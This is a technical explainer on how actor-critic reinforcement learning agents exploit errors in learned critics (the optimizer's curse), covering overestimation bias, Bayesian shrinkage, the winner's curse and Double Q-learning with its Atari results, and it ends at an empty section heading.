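# The optimizer's curse in actor-critic learning, and pessimism as a defense

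## How an actor is trained against a learned judge

Actor-critic learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error. These methods train two models together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Reward often arrives long after the action that earned it, so these methods train the actor largely on the critic's estimates. Many of them adjust the actor to make those estimates as high as possible.

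The critic is also a trained model, and it makes mistakes. An actor trained to maximize the critic's output drifts toward actions the critic overestimates, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The chosen action then tends to be worse than estimated, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The usual defense in reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means scoring uncertain actions below the best estimate of their value. Image generators and language models can also learn from the score of a second trained model. The term "learned judge" covers any trained model, including a critic, whose score another model is trained to raise.

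### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state *s* of its environment at each time step (for example, the pixels on a game screen or the joint angles of a robot) and takes an action *a*. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*, and moves to a new state *s′*. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, or actor, and is written π. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(*a*|*s*), and the agent draws from that distribution.

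The agent's objective is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

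The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the average of these Q-values over the actions that the policy would take there.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the definitions with an agent that moves up or down a column of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the top cell. Moving up from the middle cell is worth only 0.73, because the agent needs two extra steps to return there. If γ is 0, only the final step has any value, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to go either way. If γ is 1, up and down are worth the same in the middle cell, because both can still lead to the bottom exit.

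### How the critic learns

The direct way to estimate a Q-value is to run the policy to the end many times and average the returns. Such averages are correct in expectation, but they are noisy, because each return adds up many random rewards, and learning has to wait for the episode to finish. Most critics learn by temporal-difference learning instead. It rests on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

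$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right], \quad a' \sim \pi(s')$$

After a single step the agent knows the actual reward *r*, and the critic supplies an estimate for everything that follows. Their discounted sum is the temporal-difference target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

The hat marks the critic's estimate, not the true value. Training moves the estimate for (*s*, *a*) toward *y*, usually by reducing the squared difference between them.

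Murphy traces this process in the column of cells, starting with every estimate at zero and replacing each old estimate with its new target. In the first episode the agent reaches the bottom exit, and the estimate for moving down from the lowest cell becomes 1. In the second episode the middle cell's estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the top cell's becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training a critic on targets that contain its own estimate for the next state is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping also passes on errors, so an estimate of 1.2 for the lowest cell would have made the middle cell's estimate 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

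A table can hold the Q-values for three cells, but screen images or joint angles require a neural network. Adjusting the network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, including the next state, on which the target depends. Murphy describes such a network as "chasing its own tail". The problem is usually addressed with a target network, a second copy of the critic that lags behind the first and computes the target *y*. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), each update moves the copy only 0.5 percent of the way toward the current critic.

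A replay buffer stores past transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), and the critic trains on random batches of them. This lets it use each transition many times and keeps a batch from being a run of consecutive steps. The stored actions come from older versions of the policy, so the learning method must be off-policy, meaning that it can evaluate one policy using another policy's actions. Combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data can make learning unstable. Murphy describes a seven-state example in which every reward is zero and the critic's parameters still grow without limit. The policy being evaluated never changes in that example, so this failure doesn't require an actor trained to maximize the critic's scores and is a different problem from the optimizer's curse.

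Off-policy learning can be online or offline. An online agent keeps acting and adds new data as it learns, while an offline agent has only a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an existing system. This matters because new data can correct the critic's errors. When an online agent tries an overestimated action, it receives a lower reward than expected, and that transition enters the buffer and pulls the estimate down. An offline agent never gets this correction, so it has to rely on the dataset's coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

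### Where the critic is wrong

The learned critic equals the true value plus an error:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \varepsilon(s,a)$$

The error arises because the critic is trained on finitely many transitions, its network extrapolates to actions absent from them, and its targets contain earlier estimates. Once a critic is trained, ε is a fixed function, positive for some actions and negative for others. Another training run, with different data and initial weights, would have produced a different function. A critic is unbiased at (*s*, *a*) if ε(*s*, *a*) averages to zero over all the runs that might have occurred. This definition applies to an action fixed in advance, so even an unbiased critic's error may not average to zero at an action chosen because its score was high.

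### Three ways to use a critic

**Taking the maximum.** When there are only a few possible actions, the agent can score each one with the critic and take the one with the highest score. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, chooses among joystick moves this way. It has no separate actor because the critic's scores determine the policy.

Errors alter the choice only when they change which action comes out on top. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.9, and the errors are −0.06 and +0.07. The estimates are then 0.94 and 0.97, and the agent takes the worse action. An equal error on both, however large, would have left the choice alone. But Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, also puts the maximum into the critic's target:

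$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')$$

The error in the highest-valued action's estimate therefore carries into the critic's next round of training. Fujimoto and colleagues note that even errors that average zero before the maximum is taken produce a consistent overestimate afterward.

**Following the pathwise gradient.** A robot's motor torques vary continuously, and nobody can list them all. The alternative is a network π with parameters φ that outputs one action for each state, together with a rule for improving it. If *J*(φ) is the policy's expected return, the deterministic policy gradient is

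$$\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, \nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_{\phi}(s)}\ \nabla_{\phi}\, \pi_{\phi}(s) \,\right]$$

This is the chain rule. The factor on the left gives the direction in which to change the action so that its value rises, and the factor on the right gives the change in parameters that moves the action that way. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used algorithm of this type, draws the states from a replay buffer and substitutes the learned critic for the true Q-value. Its actor receives no reward directly. All it gets is the critic's slope, which contains the slope of the error:

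$$\nabla_a \hat{Q}(s,a) = \nabla_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \nabla_a\, \varepsilon(s,a)$$

Small errors in the critic can therefore do harm if they change steeply with the action. In an invented example, the action is a single number *a*, its true value is −*a*², and the critic's error is 0.1 sin(10*a*). The best action is 0. The error never exceeds 0.1 and averages to zero across actions. But at *a* = 0 the true slope is zero and the error's slope is 1, so the update pushes the actor away from the optimum. The actor settles near *a* = 0.13, where the critic's estimate is about +0.08 and the true value is about −0.02.

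The loss in this case is small, but the critic stays fixed. In training, the critic's targets use the actor's own choices, and Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces it. They also warn that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the value estimate. Murphy considers the method's use of a gradient an advantage because a gradient carries more information than a single score, but the same gradient also leads the actor efficiently to wherever the critic's error is high.

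**Reinforcing sampled actions.** The critic's slope isn't always available or meaningful, for example when the action is a word. A stochastic policy can then draw an action, obtain its score, and raise or lower the probability of that action in proportion:

$$\nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \hat{Q}(s,a)\, \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_{\phi}(a|s) \,\right]$$

Here ε affects the policy only through its values at the actions the policy samples. Actions with positive errors gain probability because of those errors, so the policy samples them more often and their probability rises further. The policy can't follow the gradient of ε directly, as a DDPG actor can. It has to sample an overestimated action before it can exploit the error, which may slow the drift toward such actions but doesn't prevent it.

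There is an important exception. In the classic REINFORCE algorithm the weight on each sampled action is the return *G* that the agent actually received. Returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline *b*(*s*), often a critic's estimate of the state's value, and use *G* − *b*(*s*) as the weight. The baseline depends on the state and not on the action, and its average contribution to the gradient is zero:

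$$\sum_a \pi_{\phi}(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_{\phi} \log \pi_{\phi}(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_{\phi} \sum_a \pi_{\phi}(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_{\phi} 1 = 0$$

Suppose a policy picks two actions equally often, and they return 10 and 12. A sensible baseline of 11 gives their updates weights of −1 and +1. A bad baseline of 100 gives weights of −90 and −88. Each update now makes the sampled action less likely, but the push against the worse action is still stronger by 2, so the average update is exactly the same and the bad baseline only adds noise. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) note in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that a critic used as a baseline can be useful even when it is bad, but a policy optimized against an incorrect value function may turn out bad and never explore enough for the critic to recover.

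The protection disappears once the critic's estimate replaces part of the return. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a common descendant of REINFORCE, weights each action by *r* + γ*V̂*(*s′*) − *V̂*(*s*), where *V̂* is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The last term is a harmless baseline, but the estimate for *s′* can bias the update because it replaces all later rewards and its error depends on where the action led. Murphy describes this as accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. Many algorithms compromise by using several real rewards before adding the estimate.

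### Other learned judges

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models that learns to produce realistic images or other data. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real examples. The generator is trained by following the pathwise gradient of the discriminator's score. Pfau and Vinyals show that this is a modified actor-critic method in an environment without states, so the discriminator, unlike a critic, is trained without bootstrapping.

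A reward model is the judge in much of language model training. It learns from human or other judgments to score outputs, and the language model then learns from its own sampled text, using these scores as the reward.

All these judges learn from limited data, and none is exact. A judge's errors may be small and cancel out on a held-out set of examples, but training moves the actor away from those examples and toward whatever the judge scores highest. A judge that is right on average can therefore be wrong about the actions the actor learns to prefer.

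## The optimizer's curse: why the option that looks best disappoints

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option and usually recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that the recommended option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated. Similarly, a student's best grade out of ten exams overstates the student's ability, even if each exam is fair.

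### The result and its proof

Suppose a decision maker has *n* options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ. An option's true value is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A real analysis gives only noisy estimates *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ (here *V* stands for an estimate, not the value of a state). Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero over repeated analyses.

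Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option that is truly best. The decision maker expects *V*ᵢ and gets μᵢ. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between outcome and estimate the postdecision surprise, and Smith and Winkler took over the term. Disappointment is the same difference with the sign reversed, *V*ᵢ − μᵢ. The proof takes one line:

$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_i - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

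The first inequality holds because *j* is truly best, so μⱼ is at least as large as μᵢ. The second holds because *i* has the highest estimate, so *V*ᵢ is at least as large as *V*ⱼ. The right-hand side averages zero, because *j* depends only on the true values and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V_i - \mu_i\,] \ge 0$$

*V*ᵢ itself can be biased, because the option labeled *i* changes from one analysis to the next, and an option is more likely to become *i* when its error is positive. The proof assumes nothing else about the errors, which may be large or small, correlated or independent. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that works through the result, adds that the average disappointment is zero only if *j* is certain to be chosen, and positive otherwise.

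When an agent chooses among actions, the true values are the Q-values, the estimates are the critic's scores, and the disappointment is the critic's error ε at the chosen action.

### Three options

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three is too low only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

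In the next example the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, so neighboring options have a spacing of Δ. The 2006 paper's figures for expected disappointment in this case were far too low. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to a simulation error and published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. At a spacing of 1.0, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The original probabilities of choosing the best option were correct. The last column of the table below is a further calculation from the same normal distributions, and gives the average true value lost by not always choosing the best option.

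| Spacing Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option | Average loss from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

Noisy estimates can lead a decision maker to expect too much of an option, even when it is the best one, or to choose the wrong option. When the three options are equally good, the overestimate is largest, but the choice does no harm because no option is better than another. When the options are far apart in value, both problems are small. The expected loss from choosing wrongly is greatest in between, where the options differ enough to matter but not enough to be ranked reliably from noisy estimates.

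The row for a spacing of 1.0 shows how the two harms combine. The best option is worth 1. The decision maker picks the middle option about 22 percent of the time, which costs 1, and the worst about 5 percent of the time, which costs 2. That makes an average loss of 0.32, so the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. Its estimate averages 1.22. The disappointment of 0.54 therefore has two parts:

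$$\underbrace{V_i - \mu_i}_{0.54} \;=\; \underbrace{(V_i - \mu_j)}_{0.22} \;+\; \underbrace{(\mu_j - \mu_i)}_{0.32}$$

The first part is the amount by which the forecast exceeds the best option's true value, and the second is the loss from choosing wrongly. The first part equals the misprinted figure, and the same is true in the other rows, to within rounding. The original simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's.

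In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) describes the mistake as taking the winning estimate at face value when predicting the result, not as making a bad decision. That is fair when the decision maker has no better way to choose, but a wrong forecast often leads to a wrong decision later. Suppose the three equal options are projects that cost 0.5 each and bring in nothing. The highest of the three revenue estimates averages 0.85, so a firm that trusts it will often go ahead when it should have done nothing.

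### What makes the curse larger or smaller

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, because a longer list is more likely to contain an estimate that is far too high. With equal true values and independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler's figures rise from 0.56 standard deviations for two options to 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The growth slows as the list gets longer. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options. For a thousand options, the value is about 3.2.

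Noisier estimates also increase the disappointment. If the options are equally good, the disappointment is proportional to the noise, so three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2 give an average disappointment of 1.7. If the options differ in value, the chance of choosing the wrong one depends on the spacing between them relative to the noise. Options 2 apart with a noise of 2 lead to wrong choices as often as options 1 apart with a noise of 1, but to twice the disappointment. Better data reduces the disappointment by shrinking the errors and making the best option easier to recognize.

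Positively correlated errors reduce the curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the disappointment averages zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, the decision maker always picks that option, and the disappointment is 1 every time.

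Correlation between errors matters when the options form a continuum, such as the possible torques of a motor. A neural network gives similar actions similar scores, usually with similar errors, so a million closely spaced torques don't provide a million independent chances of a lucky error, but the curse remains. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for a decision rule chosen to minimize the average cost on a sample of data. On average, the cost measured on that sample is no higher than the true cost, and usually lower. The paper relates this to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data.

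### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's true value. The decision maker expresses what they knew before seeing the estimates as a prior, a probability distribution over the true values. They then use Bayes' rule to update the prior with the estimates, and rank the options by their posterior means, the averages of the updated distributions.

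When both the prior and the noise are normal, the calculation is simple. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate *V*ᵢ has noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the posterior mean is

$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula pulls each estimate toward the prior mean, and it pulls noisy estimates harder. This adjustment, called shrinkage, differs slightly from pessimism because it raises estimates that lie below the prior mean, whereas a lower confidence bound lowers every estimate by a multiple of its uncertainty.

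If every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and both the prior and the noise have standard deviation 1, estimates of 1.3 and 1.0 shrink to 0.65 and 0.5. The forecast is now realistic, but the choice is the same and just as likely to be wrong, and only better information can reduce that risk.

When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option ranks first. Under the same prior, suppose one option has an estimate of 1.0 with a noise of 0.2, and another has an estimate of 1.3 with a noise of 1. The first estimate shrinks to 1.0 × 1/1.04 = 0.96, and the second to 1.3 × 1/2 = 0.65. The option with the lower original estimate is the better choice, because much of the other's lead is probably luck.

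One reader of the LessWrong post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 because it has the highest label gets 15 fewer coins than the number on the label and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

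Another reader objects that adjusted estimates are just a new set of estimates, so choosing the highest of them should bring the curse back. The answer depends on what is held fixed. The original estimates are unbiased for fixed true values: if an option is worth 2, its estimates average 2. Posterior means don't have this property, and with a shrinkage factor of one half they would average 1 for that option. They are right in a different sense, which is that among all cases with the same estimates, the true values average out to the posterior means. Someone making a decision knows the estimates and not the true values, so this second property is the relevant one. If *k* is the option with the highest posterior mean, then

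$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mu_k \mid V_1, \dots, V_n\,] = \hat{\mu}_k$$

The estimates determine which option is *k*, so conditioning on them already accounts for the selection, and the expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also argues that the choices improve. Given any set of estimates, *k* has the highest expected true value, so no other rule using the same estimates can do better on average.

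### When the prior is unknown or wrong

These guarantees hold only if the prior matches the distribution from which the true values come. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy's reliance on probability distributions, asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" A wrong prior can leave the corrected estimates too high or too low.

A prior that is too wide corrects too little. In the example with three options worth zero and a noise of 1, someone who believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 1 will halve every estimate, which reduces the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.42. Someone who believes that the standard deviation is 3 will multiply every estimate by 0.9, which reduces the disappointment only to 0.76. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people who know little tend to choose wide priors, so in practice some of the curse usually remains.

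A prior that is too narrow makes the decision maker too skeptical. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the choice is between an estimate of 0.5 with a noise of 0.2 and an estimate of 1.3 with a noise of 1. Under the correct prior, the expected values are 0.48 and 0.65, so the noisier option is better. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5, they come out as 0.43 and 0.26, and the decision maker wrongly turns the noisier option down.

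The usual reply is to estimate the prior from data. Smith and Winkler propose a hierarchical prior, which treats the average true value as unknown too and shrinks each estimate partly toward the average of all the estimates. In the example of the boxes of coins, the nine uncertain labels average 48.6, and their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so almost all the spread is noise, and the boxes' contents must differ very little. A prior estimated from these figures shrinks the label of 60 to 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. The margin is small and so is the sample of nine boxes, but the method picks the right box without anyone supplying a prior.

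Companies that run thousands of experiments have much more data for estimating a prior. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, compares the results, and launches the version that does best. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that the measured effects of the selected versions are too high. They also concede that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection. Their own method at Meta estimates the prior from data and adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, to limit the error if the prior is wrong. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method had less bias than existing methods in simulations and on real experiments at Meta, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.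 Meta was evaluating its own method, in a favorable setting where each new experiment resembles many earlier ones. It is harder to know whether any prior is good enough when a powerful optimizer searches for options unlike any seen before.

Some corrections need no prior. One is to make two independent estimates of each option, choose with the first and forecast with the second. The errors in the second estimate didn't affect the choice, so the forecast is unbiased, but the choice rests on only part of the data. Double Q-learning, an early remedy for overestimation in reinforcement learning, uses the same idea. *Inference on Winners* instead derives estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option came out on top. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several such corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best everywhere. Cross-fitting,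 a more elaborate way of splitting the data, worked best when the options were similar. When they were very different, the uncorrected estimate did best, which is consistent with the small disappointments at the bottom of the table above. These methods correct the forecast, but they give the decision maker no reason to prefer a precise estimate to a noisy one.

Ben-Haim's alternative starts with a minimum acceptable value. It picks the option whose estimate could be too high by the most, measured in units of that option's uncertainty, without the true value falling below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, an estimate of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2 can be too high by 2.5 units, while an estimate of 1.3 with an uncertainty of 1 can be too high by only 0.8, so the rule picks the first option. With a minimum of 1.1, it picks the second, because the first estimate is already below the minimum.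 The rule needs no prior, but someone has to set the minimum, and the choice can depend on it.

### The winner's curse in auctions

The optimizer's curse resembles the winner's curse, an older idea about auctions. According to Thaler (1988), Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, first discussed the winner's curse in 1971. Several companies bid to drill on land that is worth the same to all of them, but none knows how much it is worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the oil and may pay more than the land is worth. Thaler suggests demonstrating this in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins, and expects the average bid to be below the coins' value and the winning bid above it.

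The winner's curse arises in auctions, where many people estimate the value of the same object and the most optimistic of them wins. The optimizer's curse needs no rivals, because one person estimates many objects and picks the one that looks best. A winning bidder pays a price based on the mistaken estimate and can lose money, whereas an optimizer choosing among equal options loses nothing by the choice itself. A careful bidder bids less than their estimate, because winning would mean everyone else thought the object was worth less. The winner's curse also depends on a common value, meaning that the object is worth the same to every bidder. A collector who wins a painting they want for personal pleasure hasn't learned that it is worth less to them.

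The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse have similar mathematics, and similar factors make them worse. In an experiment reported in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), the winner's curse increased with uncertainty about an object's value and with the number of bidders. Statisticians also use "winner's curse" for the inflated results of selected experiments, as in the work on A/B tests. Those are examples of the optimizer's curse, because one experimenter picks among many options.

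### Many choices at once

Gelman, Rogard and Lu independently reached a similar result, published in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's. They studied decision trees in which chance selects one of many situations and the decision maker then chooses between two options. To value the tree, an analyst takes the higher estimate in each situation and averages over the situations. The errors of single estimates tend to cancel in that average, but the bias from choosing the higher one does not, because it is never negative. If the two options are always equal and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst overvalues the tree by 0.56 on average, however many situations it contains. As remedies, the three authors considered hierarchical Bayesian inference and the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to measure the bias.

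A reinforcement learning agent faces a similar problem because it must choose an action in every state, and bootstrapping can carry the bias from one state to another.

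## How overestimation enters and grows in value learning

When an agent picks its next action because the critic's estimate for it is high, any upward error in that estimate enters the bootstrapped target, and the critic learns the error as part of the previous action's value. The inflated value then enters the target for the action before that. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) calls this "exploitative bootstrapping" and notes that the overestimation can persist throughout training.

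### The error in a single update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the error in Q-learning, where the target contains the highest estimate for the next state. They considered a state with *m* equally good actions. Each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*e* and +*e*, so each error averages zero. The highest of *m* random numbers between 0 and 1 averages *m*/(*m* + 1), and stretching that range to run from −*e* to +*e* gives the average of the highest error:

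$$c = 2e\,\frac{m}{m+1} - e = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

Suppose all actions in a state have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error drawn uniformly from −*e* to *e*. With *e* = 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.33 on average for two actions, 0.67 for five and 0.82 for ten. The target multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ, so if the highest estimate is too high by *c* on average, the target is too high by γ*c* on average.

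Overestimation is worst when all actions are equally good. If the best action leads the second-best by more than 2*e*, errors can't change which action has the highest estimate, so the average overestimate is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be near its worst in robot navigation, because many movements lead to places of about equal merit. They expected it to be near zero in board games, because a position usually has few good moves.

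The formula depends on uniform, independent errors, but the upward bias does not. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound for errors of any origin. Suppose again that all *m* actions are equally good, that their errors sum to zero, and that the average squared error is *C*. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

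$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten actions and *C* = 1, the bound is one third. The overestimate is this small only if nine estimates are one third too high and the tenth is 3 too low, and any other arrangement gives a larger one. Although the typical overestimate grows with the number of actions, the bound shrinks because it describes this extreme arrangement.

Overestimation can also arise without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the exact values of ten equally good actions, using a different set of states for each action. The polynomials erred differently between the sampled states, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched every sample but had larger errors elsewhere, which increased the overestimation.

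### How the error accumulates

Suppose that after *k* updates every estimate is too high by *b*ₖ on average, and that fitting the critic again adds fresh errors of the same kind. The maximum then exceeds the true value by *b*ₖ + *c*, and discounting gives the next bias:

$$b_{k+1} = \gamma\,(b_k + c), \qquad b_{\infty} = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma}$$

With *e* = 1, ten actions and γ = 0.99, the bias is 0.81 after one update, 7.7 after ten and 51 after a hundred, and it settles at 81, even though no single error is larger than 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no true value can exceed 100, so a bias of 81 is equal to most of the possible range. With γ = 0.9, the same errors lead to a bias of only 7.4.

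This calculation assumes that the ten actions are equally good in every state, that their errors are independent and uniform, that episodes never end, and that each update brings new errors as large as the last. Real learning rarely meets all of these conditions. Errors that the actions share make *c* smaller, and if an episode ends after 20 steps, the bias can grow over only those 20 steps. A learner that stores each value separately in a table can average its errors away over time. Thrun and Schwartz point out that a neural network of fixed size usually can't, because some error remains however long it trains.

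They also showed how accumulated bias can reverse an agent's preferences. Their agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before, so the correct values fall with distance from the goal: 1, γ, γ² and so on. The bias rises with distance, because each extra step adds another overestimate. If γ*c*/(1 − γ) is greater than 1, or equivalently γ is greater than 1/(1 + *c*), the bias far from the goal outweighs the reward for reaching it, and the estimates increase with distance. With five actions and errors of at most 0.1, the threshold for γ is 0.9375, well below the 0.99 that many algorithms use.

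Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the best approximation method, the robot learned at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. A neural network that did worse produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1. These experiments broke several of the formula's assumptions, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on them. However, the formula can't predict the exact size of the effect in practice.

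### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Random rewards can also cause overestimation, even when the learner stores its values in a table and makes no approximation. Van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. A player can place any of 170 bets of $1, or walk away. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best action is to walk away, which is worth $0. With a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 updates of every action.

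Q-learning converges to the correct values with unlimited experience, but it was slow here because this version weighted all past targets equally, so the inflated early targets kept affecting the estimates. Giving recent targets more weight reduced the estimated values of the bets to about $9.60, which was still high enough for the player to keep betting.

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, *Q*ᴬ and *Q*ᴮ. After each transition the algorithm picks one of them at random to update. To update *Q*ᴬ, it finds the action that *Q*ᴬ ranks highest in the next state and looks up that action's value in *Q*ᴮ:

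$$y = r + \gamma\, Q^B(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$$

The two tables learn from different transitions, so the luck that gave *a*\* the highest value in *Q*ᴬ isn't repeated in *Q*ᴮ. In roulette, this brought the estimates close to the true values far sooner.

The method can underestimate, however, because the independent second estimate is right on average about the chosen action, which isn't always the best one. In the earlier example of three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with a noise of 1, the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. If *Q*ᴬ makes the choice and *Q*ᴮ supplies the value, the result also averages 0.68, which is 0.32 below the value of the best option. A single set of estimates averages 1.22, which is 0.22 too high. When the three options are equally good, no choice is inferior, so the double estimate is right on average, while the single one is 0.85 too high.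 Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is too low on average whenever there is some chance of choosing an inferior action.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver adapted the idea to DQN, the Atari-playing algorithm, as Double DQN. DQN already has a second network, called the target network, so Double DQN chooses an action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. The two networks are only partly separate because the target network is an old copy of the current one. Every 10,000 steps, the algorithm refreshes the copy, which makes the networks identical and briefly turns the method back into ordinary Q-learning.

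"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured overestimation in DQN by comparing its value estimates during training with the discounted rewards its learned policy collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by widely varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the overestimates were extreme, and as they grew, the agent's scores fell. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards it received.

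The next table gives the scores on a scale where 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is a human player's score. In the harder test, each game began at a point from a human expert's play, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves.

| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Usual start, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Human start, median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
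| Human start, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

With the usual start, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and neither scored in Montezuma's Revenge. The score on Road Runner rose from 233 to 617 percent, while the score on Centipede fell from 63 to 21 percent. Van Hasselt and colleagues used settings tuned for DQN, which put Double DQN at a disadvantage and may explain some of the losses. The results are good evidence that overestimation was hurting DQN in many games, but they don't show that reducing it always helps.

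### Why a gradient-trained actor overestimates too

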